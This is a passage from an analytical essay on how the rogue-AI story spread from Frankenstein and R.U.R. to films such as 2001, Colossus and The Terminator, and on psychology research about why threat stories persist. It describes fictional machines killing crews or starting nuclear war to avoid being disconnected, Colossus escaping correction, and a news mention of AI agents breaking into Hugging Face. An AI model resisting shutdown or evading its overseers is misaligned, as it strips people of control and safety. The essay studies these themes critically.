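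The revolt starts with a manifesto from Robots in the French port of Le Havre, which orders all Robots to kill all of mankind and then go back to work. Their leader, Radius, has already told Helena that he wants "to be master over people" instead of having a master, because people only give orders while Robots do everything. She saves him from the stamping mill, where the factory grinds up faulty Robots, and he later leads the attack on her house.

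Trapped in that house, the managers argue about whose fault it is, and each gives a different answer:

- Hallemeier, who trains the Robots, blames the Robots and nobody else.
- Alquist, the builder, blames everyone in the room, himself included, for wanting profit and progress.
- Dr. Gall, the head of research, blames himself. He secretly made some Robots more irritable, and he thinks that they stopped being machines and began to hate people.
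- Helena says that Gall did it because she asked him to. She thought that Robots who were a little more human would understand people and couldn't hate them. Domin answers that nobody can hate man more than man.
- Busman, who runs the commercial side, blames the number of Robots, and says that the customers' demand decided the number.

Busman objects to Gall's confession because Gall altered only a few hundred Robots, about one in a million, which Busman thinks makes no difference. But a revolt doesn't need many leaders, and Radius is one of the Robots Gall altered. The two explanations are compatible, since Gall's changes explain why the Robots wanted to revolt, and their numbers why they succeeded. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* finds in Busman's speech an early form of the idea that machines could destroy humanity without hating it, through numbers and momentum. It also points out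 that the cast list introduces him as a "fat, bald, short-sighted Jew", the only character with an ethnic label, so it would be rash to treat him as Čapek's spokesman.

Other details in the play suggest that Gall takes too much of the blame. Long before his changes, a Robot would occasionally drop everything and gnash its teeth. The managers called this "Robot's Cramp" and sent the Robot to the mill as defective, but Helena thought it was a sign of a soul. A London reviewer in The Spectator (1923) traced the trouble to the pain nerves that Gall gave the Robots to stop them damaging themselves, because pain was the start of a kind of consciousness. If either is right, the factory was heading for a revolt even if Helena had never visited.

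### The lost formula and the ending

The managers have a strong bargaining position because the Robots can't reproduce, and the only instructions for making them are in old Rossum's manuscript. Domin plans to sail away with it and dictate terms. He even means to expand the business after the revolt, with a factory in every country making "National Robots" who will hate the Robots of other countries and so never unite again. But Helena burned the manuscript that morning, hoping that if the factory closed, people would be needed again and would have children.

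Busman takes half a billion in cash out to the Robots, touches the electric fence meant to protect the house, and dies. The Robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom Radius spares because he works with his hands. A year later the Robots have dug a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles, and they have no room left for what they make. Eight million of them have died that year. They beg Alquist to rediscover the formula, but he is only a builder. When he asks why they killed everybody, Radius says slaughter and domination are necessary "if you would be human beings. Read history."

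In the last scene Alquist meets two Robots, Primus and a girl named after Helena, who laugh and feel shy. He threatens to dissect one of them, and each offers to die in place of the other. He sends them out into the world as Adam and Eve.

Critics disagree about how hopeful the ending of Čapek's play is. Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* calls it uplifting and religious, while the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls it close to bathos. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, is more suspicious, because in the Czech text Alquist goes on to announce that man will be lord of the universe again, the ambition that caused the disaster. English audiences in the 1920s could not have noticed this, because Selver's translation toned down the ending. It also removed a Robot called Damon, who volunteers for the dissecting table and, screaming, orders Alquist to continue.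 According to Kinyon, Čapek himself was unsure about the ending.

### What is *R.U.R.* about?

Čapek explained the play in different ways. He told London's *Saturday Review* that it was a comedy of science: "The product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands." As Jordan reports the interview, Čapek meant old Rossum to stand for the scientific materialism of the nineteenth century and young Rossum for the modern scientist, who wants to manufacture things rather than prove anything. But when George Bernard Shaw, G. K. Chesterton and others publicly discussed the play in London, Čapek complained that they paid too much attention to the Robots and said he was "much more interested in men", as Seton Hill University quotes him. Years later, in a newspaper column, Čapek (1935) described his rebellious robots as a protest against the "mechanical superstition of our times" and admitted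 that he had lost.

The idea of a slave revolt is the easiest to support because Čapek's characters use the language of slavery. Helena says that her town council bought some Robots, then changes the word to "engaged", but Domin insists on "bought". He wants to turn humanity into an aristocracy with "millions of mechanical slaves". According to the article in The Conversation, stories like this one keep producing rebellions because people assume that any real mind will want to be free. The play only partly supports this. The typist, Sulla, is intelligent and speaks four languages, yet she would let the managers cut her up without complaint. The Robots rebel only after a change in what they feel, and even then Radius wants to own people as much as to be free of them.

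Popular Science reads Čapek's play as an allegory of class war, in which the robots are the downtrodden workers and the managers are caricatures of greedy capitalists. It concludes that the story behind the myth of evil robots "doesn't care about robots at all". There is good evidence for the allegory. The manifesto addresses the Robots of the world much as Marx and Engels addressed the workers, and the one man the Robots spare is a manual labourer. But the play also has human workers, and they are the Robots' first victims. The Robots take their jobs and then shoot them for protesting, which fits poorly with the idea that the Robots represent workers. The conclusion is also too strong. Čapek cared more about the people, but he talked about products escaping human control, so he had at least some interest in the products.

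Kinyon also sees politics in the revolt, but with the sympathies reversed. She compares Radius, who talks about the rights of all Robots while wanting power for himself, to the communist leaders Čapek criticised in a 1924 essay on why he was not a communist. She explains Radius's failure using the philosopher Hegel's argument that a master needs a slave to recognise him as master. Radius wants to be lord over people but has them all killed, which leaves him nobody to rule.

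Blackbird's *R.U.R. Introduction* (2022) blames profit for the catastrophe, quoting Alquist's line to Domin that the shareholders' dividends are the ruin of mankind. The quotation stops just before Domin replies that he never did an hour's work for dividends and wanted to free people from degrading labour. In *Čapek's Modern Apocalypse*, the Czech novelist Klíma argues that Domin causes the catastrophe because he is an idealist. He thinks that Čapek, who had watched the First World War from Prague, distrusted anyone with a grand plan for improving the world. Klíma's reading is more convincing, because a play about greedy men alone would hardly need Domin's speech. But Domin's plan would have failed without the manufacturers and governments who, as Gall puts it, ordered Robots "like mad".

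Čapek added scale. The danger in his play comes from an ordinary product that customers love and nobody dares to ban, though the universities keep petitioning to limit production. People have also armed the Robots and handed over most of the work to them before any Robot disobeys, so the revolt is quick.

### Wells's colder minds

In H. G. Wells's best-known fiction no machine rebels. The nearest he came was "The Lord of the Dynamos", an 1894 short story set in a London power station. Holroyd, the brutal man in charge, bullies his Asian assistant, Azuma-zi, whom Wells describes in the racist language of the time. Holroyd boasts that the biggest dynamo is greater than any heathen idol. Azuma-zi comes to worship it and kills Holroyd by forcing him against the live machine. Later he tries to sacrifice another man, fails, and grasps the dynamo himself. The machine has no mind, and both deaths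 result from Azuma-zi's belief that it is a god.

In Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau* (1896), Moreau, a scientist driven out of England over his cruel experiments, cuts and reshapes living animals into something like people. He makes them recite a Law against going on all fours and eating flesh, and he enforces it through their memory of the pain he caused them. A puma he is operating on breaks loose and kills him. Haynes fairly groups Moreau with Frankenstein and Rossum as men who want to take God's place. But while Čapek's Robots become more human until they can replace humanity, Moreau's Beast Folk forget how to speak and turn back into animals, and they are no danger to anyone off the island.

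In *The Time Machine* (1895), Wells imagined humanity losing its place gradually, through dependence and evolution over hundreds of thousands of years. A traveller reaches the year 802,701 and meets the Eloi, who are small, pretty and helpless and never seem to work. The Morlocks run machinery underground and come up at night. The traveller concludes that the Eloi descend from the rich and the Morlocks from the workers, whom the rich pushed underground. The Morlocks still make the Eloi's clothes, but now they also eat them. The Eloi resemble the aristocracy Domin dreams of in *R.U.R.*, fed and clothed by others and free from toil. But unlike Čapek's robots, the Morlocks were not invented and did not take over in a revolt.

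In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), Martians overrun southern England within a few weeks. Mars is cooling, and they need somewhere else to live. They land in cylinders, assemble tall three-legged fighting machines, burn people with a heat ray and poison them with black smoke. They also inject blood from living people into their own veins as food. They have no quarrel with humans. On the first page Wells describes their minds as "vast and cool and unsympathetic", and a soldier tells the narrator that this isn't a war, any more than there is war "between man and ants".

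Wells defends the idea by comparing the Martians with people. He asks readers, before they judge the Martians, to remember what people have done to animals such as the bison and the dodo, and what European settlers did to the Tasmanians, whom he describes as wiped out within fifty years. (The settlers destroyed most of the Aboriginal population of Tasmania, but their descendants live there today.) If Europeans could do that to other people, he sees no reason to expect mercy from a cleverer species. The analogy shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, but not that clever minds will generally attack. The settlers wanted land and the Martians want land and blood, but a mind without such needs might leave people alone.

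In one passage, the Martians come close to artificial intelligence. They are little more than brains with tentacles. They have no stomachs, they don't sleep, and they change machines to suit the task, as people change clothes. The narrator thinks they may descend from beings rather like us, whose brains and hands developed at the expense of everything else. Without a body, he says, a brain would become "a mere selfish intelligence" with no human emotions. When he first sees one of their handling machines, which has jointed legs and many arms, it strikes him as a crab-like creature rather than a machine.

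Wells is at least as interested in the effect on people as in the fighting. After days of hiding in a ruined house, his narrator comes out into a wrecked landscape and feels "a sense of dethronement". He thinks he is no longer a master, but an animal among other animals. Shelley's creature makes Victor miserable, and Čapek's Radius makes a speech about the end of human power, but Wells spends much more time than either author on what it would be like to live as the second most intelligent species.

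### The three stories compared

*The War of the Worlds* stands for Wells here, because it is the story in which his idea is clearest.

| | *Frankenstein* | *R.U.R.* | *The War of the Worlds* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the enemy? | One student, in secret | A company, for sale, in enormous numbers | Nobody on Earth |
| Why does it attack? | Its maker and everyone else reject it, and Victor destroys its mate | A few hundred Robots come to resent their idle masters and want to rule | Its own planet is dying, and people are food or in the way |
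| Who is to blame? | Victor, for creating it or for deserting it; the creature, for the murders | Nearly everyone: scientists, shareholders, customers, governments and a well-meaning reformer | The Martians, though Wells reminds his readers of similar human crimes |
| Who survives? | Humanity, which hardly notices; the creature leaves to burn himself | One old man, and two Robots in love | Most of humanity, because bacteria kill the Martians |

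*R.U.R.* is the only one of the three that contains the whole rogue-AI plot on the scale of a species. *Frankenstein* tells it on a smaller scale, and *The War of the Worlds* has no maker. The famous film versions combine elements found in these stories. Popular Science describes Skynet in *The Terminator* as dispassionate, an enemy that strikes out of fear and without malice. People built Skynet to serve them, as they built the Robots, but its temperament is closer to the Martians' than to that of Radius or Frankenstein's creature, who both talk at length about how people have treated them. The resemblance can't prove that the film's writers borrowed anything, because a cold villain is not hard to invent independently.

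The same caution applies to Jordan's claim that *R.U.R.* owes a substantial debt to *Frankenstein*. His evidence is that in both works people try to create life, mistreat their creatures and suffer bloodshed as a result, which two writers could have thought of separately. The debt is more plausible because both plots depend on whether the creatures can reproduce. Haynes notes that the Robots beg Alquist for the formula much as the creature begs Victor for a mate. In each story, a frightened human also destroys what the creatures need to reproduce. Victor tears up the female to save humanity, and loses his friend and his wife as a result. Helena burns the manuscript for the same reason, destroying the only thing the Robots might have accepted in exchange for her friends' lives.

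Asimov's complaint about robots that "were created and destroyed their creator" accurately describes how Shelley's and Čapek's stories end, but it leaves out nearly everything before the endings. The creatures start out harmless, and humans then change, reject or arm them. A fear of robots based only on the endings could fairly be called a complex, but the full stories give at least as much reason to worry about the makers.

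None of the three writers lets people win by fighting, so the hero who defeats the machine at the end must have come from another source. Victor dies on a ship in the Arctic, still hunting the creature. In R.U.R., the managers' electric fence kills five Robots and then Busman, one of the managers. British guns bring down a few of the Martian machines, but disease stops the invasion, and Wells's narrator suspects that the future may belong to the Martians.

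## How did the plot get from the page to the blockbuster?

Very few people read *Frankenstein* when it was new. The historian Christopher Frayling estimates that only 459 copies were in circulation during the first six years (cited in Hart's *Frankenstein on Stage*, 2018). In 1823 the story became a popular play, which could reach that many people in one evening. Since then most people have probably met the story on stage or screen, in versions that left out much of the creature's side of the argument.

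### The creature loses his voice

Richard Brinsley Peake, a prolific writer of farces and melodramas, adapted *Frankenstein* as *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein*. It opened at the English Opera House in London on 28 July 1823 and had run for 37 performances by early October. Shelley saw it and was struck by how eagerly the audience watched. "I found myself famous," she wrote in a letter that Film Comment quotes.

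The creature had light blue skin, and T. P. Cooke, a former sailor, played him entirely in mime. In one scene he tried to catch notes of music out of the air with his hands, and in another he carried off Victor's little brother with relish. At the end an avalanche buried the creature and Victor.

The play's creature is mute, so he can't accuse Victor of abandoning him, ask for a mate or promise to go and live in South America. Audiences could still pity him, and a critic in *The Examiner* joked that the play must be a satire on British rule in Ireland, which created monsters and then shot them for being monsters. But the reviewer for *The Times* objected to the creature's gentle moments and wanted a clearer moral, with the creature simply as Victor's punishment.

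The novel leaves it unclear whether Victor's crime was making the creature or deserting him. Peake gave the story a clearer moral by calling his play *Presumption*, and the playbills described Victor's crime as presuming to look too far into the mysteries of nature. The moral was probably a sensible precaution, since the Shelleys had a reputation for atheism and a few "zealous friends of morality" were soon handing out leaflets against the play. *It lives!*, an article on the novel's life in the theatre, argues that the plays may have inspired Shelley's revisions for the 1831 edition, which included the word "presumption". Shelley had seen Peake's play, but she could have chosen so common a word without its help. If the plays did influence her, some of the best evidence for reading *Frankenstein* as a warning against playing God comes from revisions inspired by the stage versions.

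Other theatres copied the success, and before the end of 1823 London had two more serious versions and three parodies, one of them about a tailor named Frankenstitch who planned to sew together parts of several bodies. In 1826 Henry Milner staged a version for the working-class audience of the Coburg theatre, with several murders in full view. Hart credits Milner with first showing the apparatus that brings the creature to life, which Peake had kept behind a door and Shelley had barely described. AM Digital's *Playing God* points out that Peake's additions to the story, including a comic servant called Fritz, also kept turning up in later adaptations.

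Fritz is still there in Universal's *Frankenstein* (1931), the film that made Boris Karloff's flat-headed monster famous. Its director, James Whale, worked from a 1927 play rather than directly from the novel. Karloff's creature is mute, as Cooke's was, but he now has a criminal brain. According to the film channel TCM, Fritz goes to steal a brain for the experiment and picks an "abnormal" one by mistake. The National Library of Medicine's *Transformation of a Monster* explains that the criminal brain is there to account for the monster's urge to kill.

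The criminal's brain took more out of the story than the muteness did. Shelley's creature says that misery made him a fiend, and a reader can believe him or not. If he was born with a criminal's brain, nobody needs to ask how people treated him. Whale didn't apply the idea consistently, because Fritz torments the creature with a torch and Karloff plays him as frightened at least as often as cruel. Whale also filmed a scene in which the creature drowns a little girl without meaning to, the plainest sign that he meant no harm, but the original release left it out as too shocking.

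The ending changed too. Villagers with torches trap the creature in a burning windmill, so this time people win by fighting. Frankenstein dies in the novel, but here the man who caused the trouble goes home to his bride, and his father looks forward to a grandson. The film made money, so Universal brought the monster back in *Bride of Frankenstein* (1935), where he learns to speak a little, and then in six more films between 1939 and 1948. The British studio Hammer made another seven between 1957 and 1974.

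### Čapek's robots turn to metal

*R.U.R.* spread much faster than *Frankenstein* had. The National Theatre in Prague postponed its opening, and an amateur company in Hradec Králové, which was supposed to wait, staged the play anyway on 2 January 1921. Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek’s robots took on a life of their own* reports that the National Theatre fined the amateurs heavily. The theatre's own production opened on 25 January and stayed in the repertoire for six years.

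The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the play's first foreign productions in Aachen, Germany, in 1921; Warsaw, Belgrade and New York in 1922; London, Vienna, Berlin and Zurich in 1923; and Paris, Tokyo, Budapest and Krakow in 1924. The play ran for 184 performances in New York and 126 in London. Radio Prague International's *Karel Čapek’s ‘robots’ at 100* dates its thirty or so translations to 1923 or earlier. That seems early, since the Ministry lists only twelve foreign cities by 1924, though its list may be incomplete. It was the first play the BBC broadcast in full on radio and, in 1938, the first science fiction the BBC put on television.

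Some New York critics found the play fresh. Blackbird's *Producer’s Note* (2022) reprints the praise that the producers put in the 1923 edition, including John Corbin's compliment in *The New York Times* on "the novelty of its action". The producers would have left out bad reviews. Corbin's review ran under the headline "A Czechoslovak Frankenstein", so on the morning after the American premiere at least one newspaper was already using Frankenstein to explain the new story.

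The adapters of *R.U.R.* cut Alquist's closing speech, which is missing from both published American editions (Blackbird, 2022), but the costumes changed the play's meaning more. In the first scene the Robots dress like everyone else, and the early New York production kept the human clothes. In Berlin in 1923, the designer Friedrich Kiesler distorted the Robots' voices. By 1929, a New York production had dressed them in metal breastplates and riveted helmets, so they no longer looked human.

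Čapek's own stage directions had left room for this. *Prove You're Not a Robot* (Bolton, 2024) explains that they put the Robots in belted linen blouses with brass numbers after the first scene, so that the audience can tell who is who. A numbered blouse still marks a class of person, as a prison uniform does, whereas metal marks another kind of thing. Engelsberg Ideas argues that the change to metal turned a play about what war and industry do to people into one about fear of the robots themselves.

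In a 1935 newspaper column, translated as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*, Karel Čapek objected to his creations' new "limbs of metal". He had just read that a film made in Moscow showed mechanical robots trampling the world. He refused with horror any responsibility for the idea that life, love or rebellion could awaken in cogwheels. Although he had written the first robot uprising, he thought an uprising of machines was nonsense, and even an insult to life. His own Robots could rebel because they were almost alive, but later writers kept the rebellion without that explanation.

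### Wells goes to see *Metropolis*

Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* opened in Berlin in January 1927. The rich live high up in a vast city while workers labour far below. The English version calls the city's ruler John Masterman. His inventor, Rotwang, builds a robot. Masterman has it made into a double of Mary, a preacher the workers trust, and sends it to provoke them into a riot.

Wells (1927), *Mr. Wells Reviews a Current Film*, opens with "I have recently seen the silliest film." The review, of *Metropolis*, appeared in *The New York Times* that April. Wells complained that the film had taken Čapek's Robots "without apology", and joked that Rotwang had no licence for his robot from Čapek, "the original patentee". He also recognised Shelley's monster, which he thought had already inspired too many German inventions, and "decaying fragments" of his own novel *The Sleeper Awakes*.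 He concluded that the film had no originality.

Wells's review of *Metropolis* shows that a knowledgeable viewer could pick out the film's borrowed parts by 1927, five years after *R.U.R.* was praised in New York for its novelty. It is weaker evidence that people had tired of the robot revolt. The words "stale old stuff" refer to the film's vertical city, with the rich on top and the poor underneath, and most of the review is about economics. Wells thought the premise absurd because efficient machines get rid of drudges instead of creating more of them. In the version he describes, the robot does what Masterman wants instead of rebelling, which makes the film a story about misuse.

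He was also hardly a neutral judge, since he believed the film had stolen from him. BFI's *Metropolis at 90* adds that he saw a heavily cut American release rather than Lang's version. He admired *R.U.R.* and later supported Čapek for the Nobel Prize, so he didn't object to robots as such.

In the review, Wells mistakenly calls Shelley's creature a "soulless mechanical monster". In the book, the creature is made of flesh, reads *Paradise Lost* and talks at length about his soul. If even Wells remembered him as mechanical, the popular version had displaced the original by 1927, four years before Karloff played him on film.

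Wells's invaders went through similar changes. Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds* moved the Martians to New Jersey, and Hollywood moved them to California in 1953. Both kept the ending in which bacteria kill them. *Independence Day* (1996), which borrows the outline of the story without the title, replaces the bacteria with a computer virus that the heroes upload to the alien mothership, so people win by their own cleverness, a comfort Wells did not give his readers.

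### The rebel becomes a computer

Once real computers existed, writers no longer needed to give an artificial mind a humanlike body. In *The Invisible Boy* (1957), which Paula Murphy includes in her history of AI films for The Conversation (2024), the villain is a supercomputer and a friendly robot defeats it. A computer without a body is dangerous only if people have put it in charge of something, and the best-known films differ mainly in what it controls.

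*2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) sets the plot on a spaceship bound for Jupiter. HAL, the ship's computer, wants the mission to succeed. Time, like the film's sequel, blames his murders of crew members on conflicting orders to serve the crew and to hide the mission's real purpose from them. The film never states this outright. It shows HAL making a mistake, two astronauts agreeing in private to disconnect him if necessary, and HAL reading their lips. Murphy calls his motives ambiguous, which seems right. The crew lose control because they depend on HAL for everything, including opening the doors. When HAL locks one astronaut out, the astronaut gets back in through an emergency airlock and takes HAL's mind apart module by module. The film came out the year before the first Moon landing, when astronauts had to trust their lives to machines that few of them fully understood.

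In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives control of its nuclear missiles to a computer sealed inside a mountain, so that no enemy or panicking general can interfere. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus pursues the end to war that its makers asked for, but concludes that it must rule people to achieve it. It also offers to abolish famine and disease. The safeguard causes the disaster, because sealing the computer off from tampering also prevents anyone from correcting it. The film plainly reflects fears of the Cold War, in which both sides were automating parts of their defences. Murphy also sees the computer as a reflection of the overreaching ambition of its inventor, Forbin, which makes him somewhat like Victor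 Frankenstein.

Skynet, in *The Terminator* (1984), controls missiles too, but it has no plan for improving anyone's life. The sequel, *Terminator 2* (1991), explains that Skynet becomes self-aware one night in August, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it starts a nuclear war to save itself. Control fails partly because Skynet acts too fast for any human to step in. A soldier from the future says in the first film that it decided humanity's fate "in a microsecond". This version turned the nuclear anxiety of the early 1980s into something close to a formula, in which people trust a machine with weapons, become afraid of it, and try to switch it off.

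Skynet never appears in the first Terminator film. A computer can explain a catastrophe, but it makes a poor opponent in a chase, so the film gives the rebel machine a body again. Skynet sends a killer with a metal skeleton covered in living flesh, and that killer is what audiences remember.

*The Matrix* (1999) solved the same problem with Agent Smith, a program who looks like a man in a suit. The machines won their war long ago, and they keep people in pods as a source of energy while a simulated world occupies their minds. Smith, though, is driven by hatred and calls humanity a disease. Most people don't know they have lost control, which suited a decade in which the internet was moving more of life onto screens. Unusually, the original trilogy ends with a truce.

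The Entity, the AI in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025), began as a cyberweapon. It can alter any digital record and imitate any voice, so the heroes can't trust what they see on screen or hear over the radio. By the second film it is taking over the world's nuclear arsenals one after another and needs a secure bunker to survive the war it intends to start. Control fails because governments would rather own the Entity than destroy it. The films combine a recent fear, faked evidence, with a nuclear threat borrowed from *Colossus* and Skynet. Although the Entity has no body, it works through a human agent, which gives the hero someone to fight on top of a train.

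Shelley's creature and Čapek's Radius rebel over the way people have treated them, but the computers in later films mostly don't complain of ill-treatment. In *2001*, *Colossus* and *Terminator 2*, the machine turns on people after they disconnect it or plan to. This makes the story simpler, since the plot needs no long history of neglect or exploitation, and the makers are guilty only of building the machine and trusting it. It also makes the machine's behaviour easier to believe, because being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, including world peace.

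Murphy's pattern of a constant fear in changing settings fits HAL and *The Matrix* well. It fits *Colossus*, *The Terminator* and the second Entity film less neatly, because all three are about nuclear weapons, though they span 55 years. *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for video games accidentally connects to a military computer and nearly starts a war, combines two of her settings, the Cold War and video games. So new settings add to old ones as much as they replace them. Murphy adds that films have questioned the fear more in recent decades, and that they portray some rebels as objects of pity. According to ABC News' *AI might be watching you* (2026), President Reagan watched *WarGames* the week it came out and asked his military leaders how realistic it was, and they decided that it wasn't far-fetched.

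### How a story becomes the default reference

By 1861, *Frankenstein* was a default reference, a story writers could allude to without explaining it. In *Great Expectations*, Pip compares himself to "the imaginary student pursued by the misshapen creature he had impiously made", and Dickens names neither the book nor its author. The word "impiously" is closer to Peake's playbill than to the creature's own view of what Victor did wrong. A *Time* feature on AI summarizes the novel as a parable about how stealing fire from the gods was a bad idea, which also describes the play better than the book.

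Imitation is a large part of how the plot spread, because audiences learn the pattern again from each copy. Bolton remarks that later writers have used the devices of *R.U.R.* so often that it is hard to imagine a time before they were standard. Even films that aren't about a war with machines borrow from famous rogue machines. *WALL-E* (2008) is mostly a love story between two robots, but its ship's autopilot, AUTO, closely resembles HAL. *The Mitchells vs. the Machines* (2021) plays the robot uprising for laughs, a joke that works only for people who know the serious version, as London's parodists had already found in 1823.

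Some writers knew the old stories without copying them. The Czech journalist Jaroslav Veis, who wrote the Ministry's article, visited Asimov in 1988 and asked about *R.U.R.* Asimov said he knew the play but that it hadn't influenced him significantly.

Sequels keep a character current, which a book that few people reread can't do. The *Terminator* series has six films, released from 1984 to 2019, so people born long after the first one have had a chance to see the character in a new release.

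Newspapers need pictures, and software doesn't look like anything. An editor with a story about a language model can show a server room, a chief executive or a metal skull with red eyes, and readers will recognise the skull at once. Each use of the Terminator to illustrate AI safety makes it a more obvious choice for the next story. In July 2026, ABC News published an Associated Press list of AI films, topped by a photograph of Arnold Schwarzenegger posing next to a robot. The list included *WALL-E* but opened with *The Terminator*, which the AP called "perhaps the preeminent cinematic vision" of a world leading to AI rule.

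In *The AI apocalypse feels closer than ever... Hollywood saw it coming*, a radio discussion from September 2026, three journalists from the American network NPR talked about that week's warnings from AI company insiders. The host, Elissa Nadworny, asked the other two which films about killer AI came to mind. Geoff Brumfiel chose *2001* and *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a robot wins a young man's trust and leaves him locked in to die. Scott Detrow chose *The Terminator* and later brought up *The Matrix*.

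Their answers show how films can help people explain their worries about AI. Brumfiel had been reporting on the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had read their strange messages to each other. It unsettled him that an observer can't tell what the machine has been thinking, and *Ex Machina* gave him a quick way to explain this. Explaining how researchers try to read a model's reasoning would have taken much longer. But Nadworny had asked about killer AI, so the answers can't show that such films come to mind first whenever people think of AI.

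Detrow's comparison was looser. He was thinking of the drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, which increasingly rely on AI, when he said "we saw the movie". But people aim those drones at other people, whereas Skynet stopped taking orders. A reference that everybody recognises is easy to apply to cases it doesn't fit, which adds to the impression that the plot is everywhere.

Nobody in the discussion mentioned Shelley or Čapek, and the oldest film they named was from 1968. Brumfiel wasn't sure that the world was heading for "*The Terminator* scenario just yet".

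## Are stories about threats easier to remember and retell?

Stage and film versions of *Frankenstein* kept the murders and dropped the months in which the creature cut firewood for a poor family. The adapters chose these cuts, but people who retell a story from memory also lose some parts sooner than others. Psychologists study this with transmission chains, which Acerbi's *From Storytelling to Facebook* (2022) compares to the game of broken telephone. Each person retells the story using only the previous person's written version, and at the end researchers count which original details remain.

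A small advantage in memory can become a large one as a story is retold. Suppose each person who retells a story remembers 80% of its bad events and 70% of its good ones. After ten retellings, about 11% of the bad events and 3% of the good ones are left, so a bad event is nearly four times as likely to survive.

The experiments described here used stories about subjects such as hospital infections, punctured tyres and hair dye, not AI. Also, unlike an oral tale, a film such as *The Terminator* survives unchanged as a recording even if nobody remembers it. Memory matters when people later joke about the film or compare something to it.

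### Bad news survives better than good

In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues tested for negativity bias by passing a story along 92 chains of four people. The story contained clearly good events, clearly bad events and ambiguous ones. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and more of the ambiguous events turned bad with each retelling.

The change in the ambiguous events may matter more for stories about machines. A computer that locks a door may have broken down, followed an order or decided to trap somebody. If people retell such scenes as they retold the ambiguous events in this experiment, the machine will tend to become the villain, and some stories about accidents will become stories about revolt. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't include machines.

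The researchers also expected anxious people to pass on more of the bad news. They showed participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety, but the anxious ones did not favour bad events any more than the others did. In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion named after the paper, Thomas Müller commented that he would have liked a comparison group that watched no video. Even so, the result is some evidence against the idea that frightening stories spread because people are already frightened. It is weak evidence about the Cold War, because a video changes someone's mood for a few minutes and the threat of nuclear war lasted for decades.

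Piers Kelly raised a more serious objection in the same discussion. The participants were retelling what looked like fiction, which needs a problem to have a plot, whereas people will tolerate a true story that is dull. If Kelly is right, the experiment shows what people think a good story needs and may have little to do with an instinct about danger. This hardly matters for rogue-AI stories in general, since they are fiction too, but it weakens the case for revolt in particular, because the problem in a story can just as well be that a lonely man has fallen in love with his operating system.

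Factual messages change in a similar way, which suggests that Kelly's point is not the whole explanation. PsyPost describes a study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues, who gave the first person in each chain of ten six media articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient. The messages became shorter and less accurate as they passed along the chain. James Winters, another participant in the online discussion, adds that statements about harm spread more easily than statements about benefits, although some people emphasized the benefits instead. Jagiello and Hills (2018) later ran more chains about risk. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* reports their suggestion that people late in a chain trust a peer's message so much that they disregard the positive half of balanced information.

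Acerbi ran a tighter comparison and registered the predictions in advance. For each kind of content, Acerbi wrote two versions of a story that differed in a single detail. In the disgust story, 500 people catch a disease in a hospital. In one version the likely source is faeces in the toilets, and in the other, people catch it by touching each other. Sixty chains of three people retold each version, for a total of 1,080 participants.

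People retained more of a story when it contained bad news or danger than when it had a neutral detail instead. The estimated advantage in the statistical model was 0.126 for bad news and 0.098 for danger. For disgust it was 0.040, too small to distinguish from chance. This was surprising because disgusting details had done well in earlier experiments, and it is a reason not to rely too much on any one of these results. Acerbi also used only one story for each kind of content, and compared bad news with neutral news rather than with good news.

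There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022), a review of the field, describes a 1991 study in which researchers planted rumours on an American university campus. Rumours that predicted something unpleasant spread more widely than those that predicted something pleasant.

### Why people might believe warnings more readily

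In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) argue that people evolved to believe warnings more readily than promises because disbelieving a true warning usually does more harm than believing a false one. They call this tendency negatively biased credulity. They compare the mind to a smoke detector, which manufacturers set to go off even when somebody burns toast because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire.

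An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A forager hears that a certain berry is poisonous and thinks there is a 10% chance that the claim is true. If the forager avoids the berry, they miss a meal, which is a loss of one unit. If they eat it and it is poisonous, they lose 100 units.

- If the forager believes the warning, the average cost is 0.9 units, because there is a 90% chance of missing a perfectly good meal.
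- If the forager ignores it, the average cost is 10 units, because there is a 10% chance of losing 100.

Believing is much better than not believing, even though the warning is probably false. That would hold until the chance of poison fell to about 1%.

If the forager instead hears that berries grow on a distant hill, ignoring a true tip means missing a meal, and believing a false one means wasting a walk. If these losses are about equal, it makes sense to believe the tip only when it is more likely to be true than false. In other cases the wasted walk might be a much smaller or larger loss than the missed meal, so Fessler and colleagues see no general reason for people to be especially credulous or sceptical about benefits.

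The argument depends on precautions doing little harm. If there were little else to eat, so that avoiding the berry did 50 units of harm instead of one, the forager should believe the warning only if the chance of poison were above one in three. The asymmetry also concerns the average warning over a long evolutionary past, so it can't show that any particular warning is true.

Fessler and colleagues tested the idea by writing ten facts in two forms, one that stressed a hazard and one that stressed a benefit. American volunteers rated how true each statement was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, 202 people gave the hazard versions an average of 4.74 and the benefit versions 4.34. In the second, 977 people gave them 4.59 and 4.16. Both differences were moderate, at 0.55 and 0.58 standard deviations by the researchers' measure. People who thought the world was a dangerous place showed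 a slightly larger gap.

The researchers then looked for the same imbalance in culture. They collected 220 popular urban legends from websites and asked seven students whether each one described a hazard, a benefit, both or neither. The students found hazards about three times as often as benefits (1,198 judgments against 375). In 219 supernatural beliefs from 60 cultures around the world, hazards were about one and a half times as common as benefits.

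These counts fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations. People may invent more stories about hazards in the first place, or hazards may make better plots. Fessler and colleagues also say they can't separate the effect of believing warnings from the effect of noticing and remembering bad things. Legends about hazards don't have to be grim, either. Stubbersfield cites an analysis of 260 urban legends, which evoked amusement more often than any other emotion.

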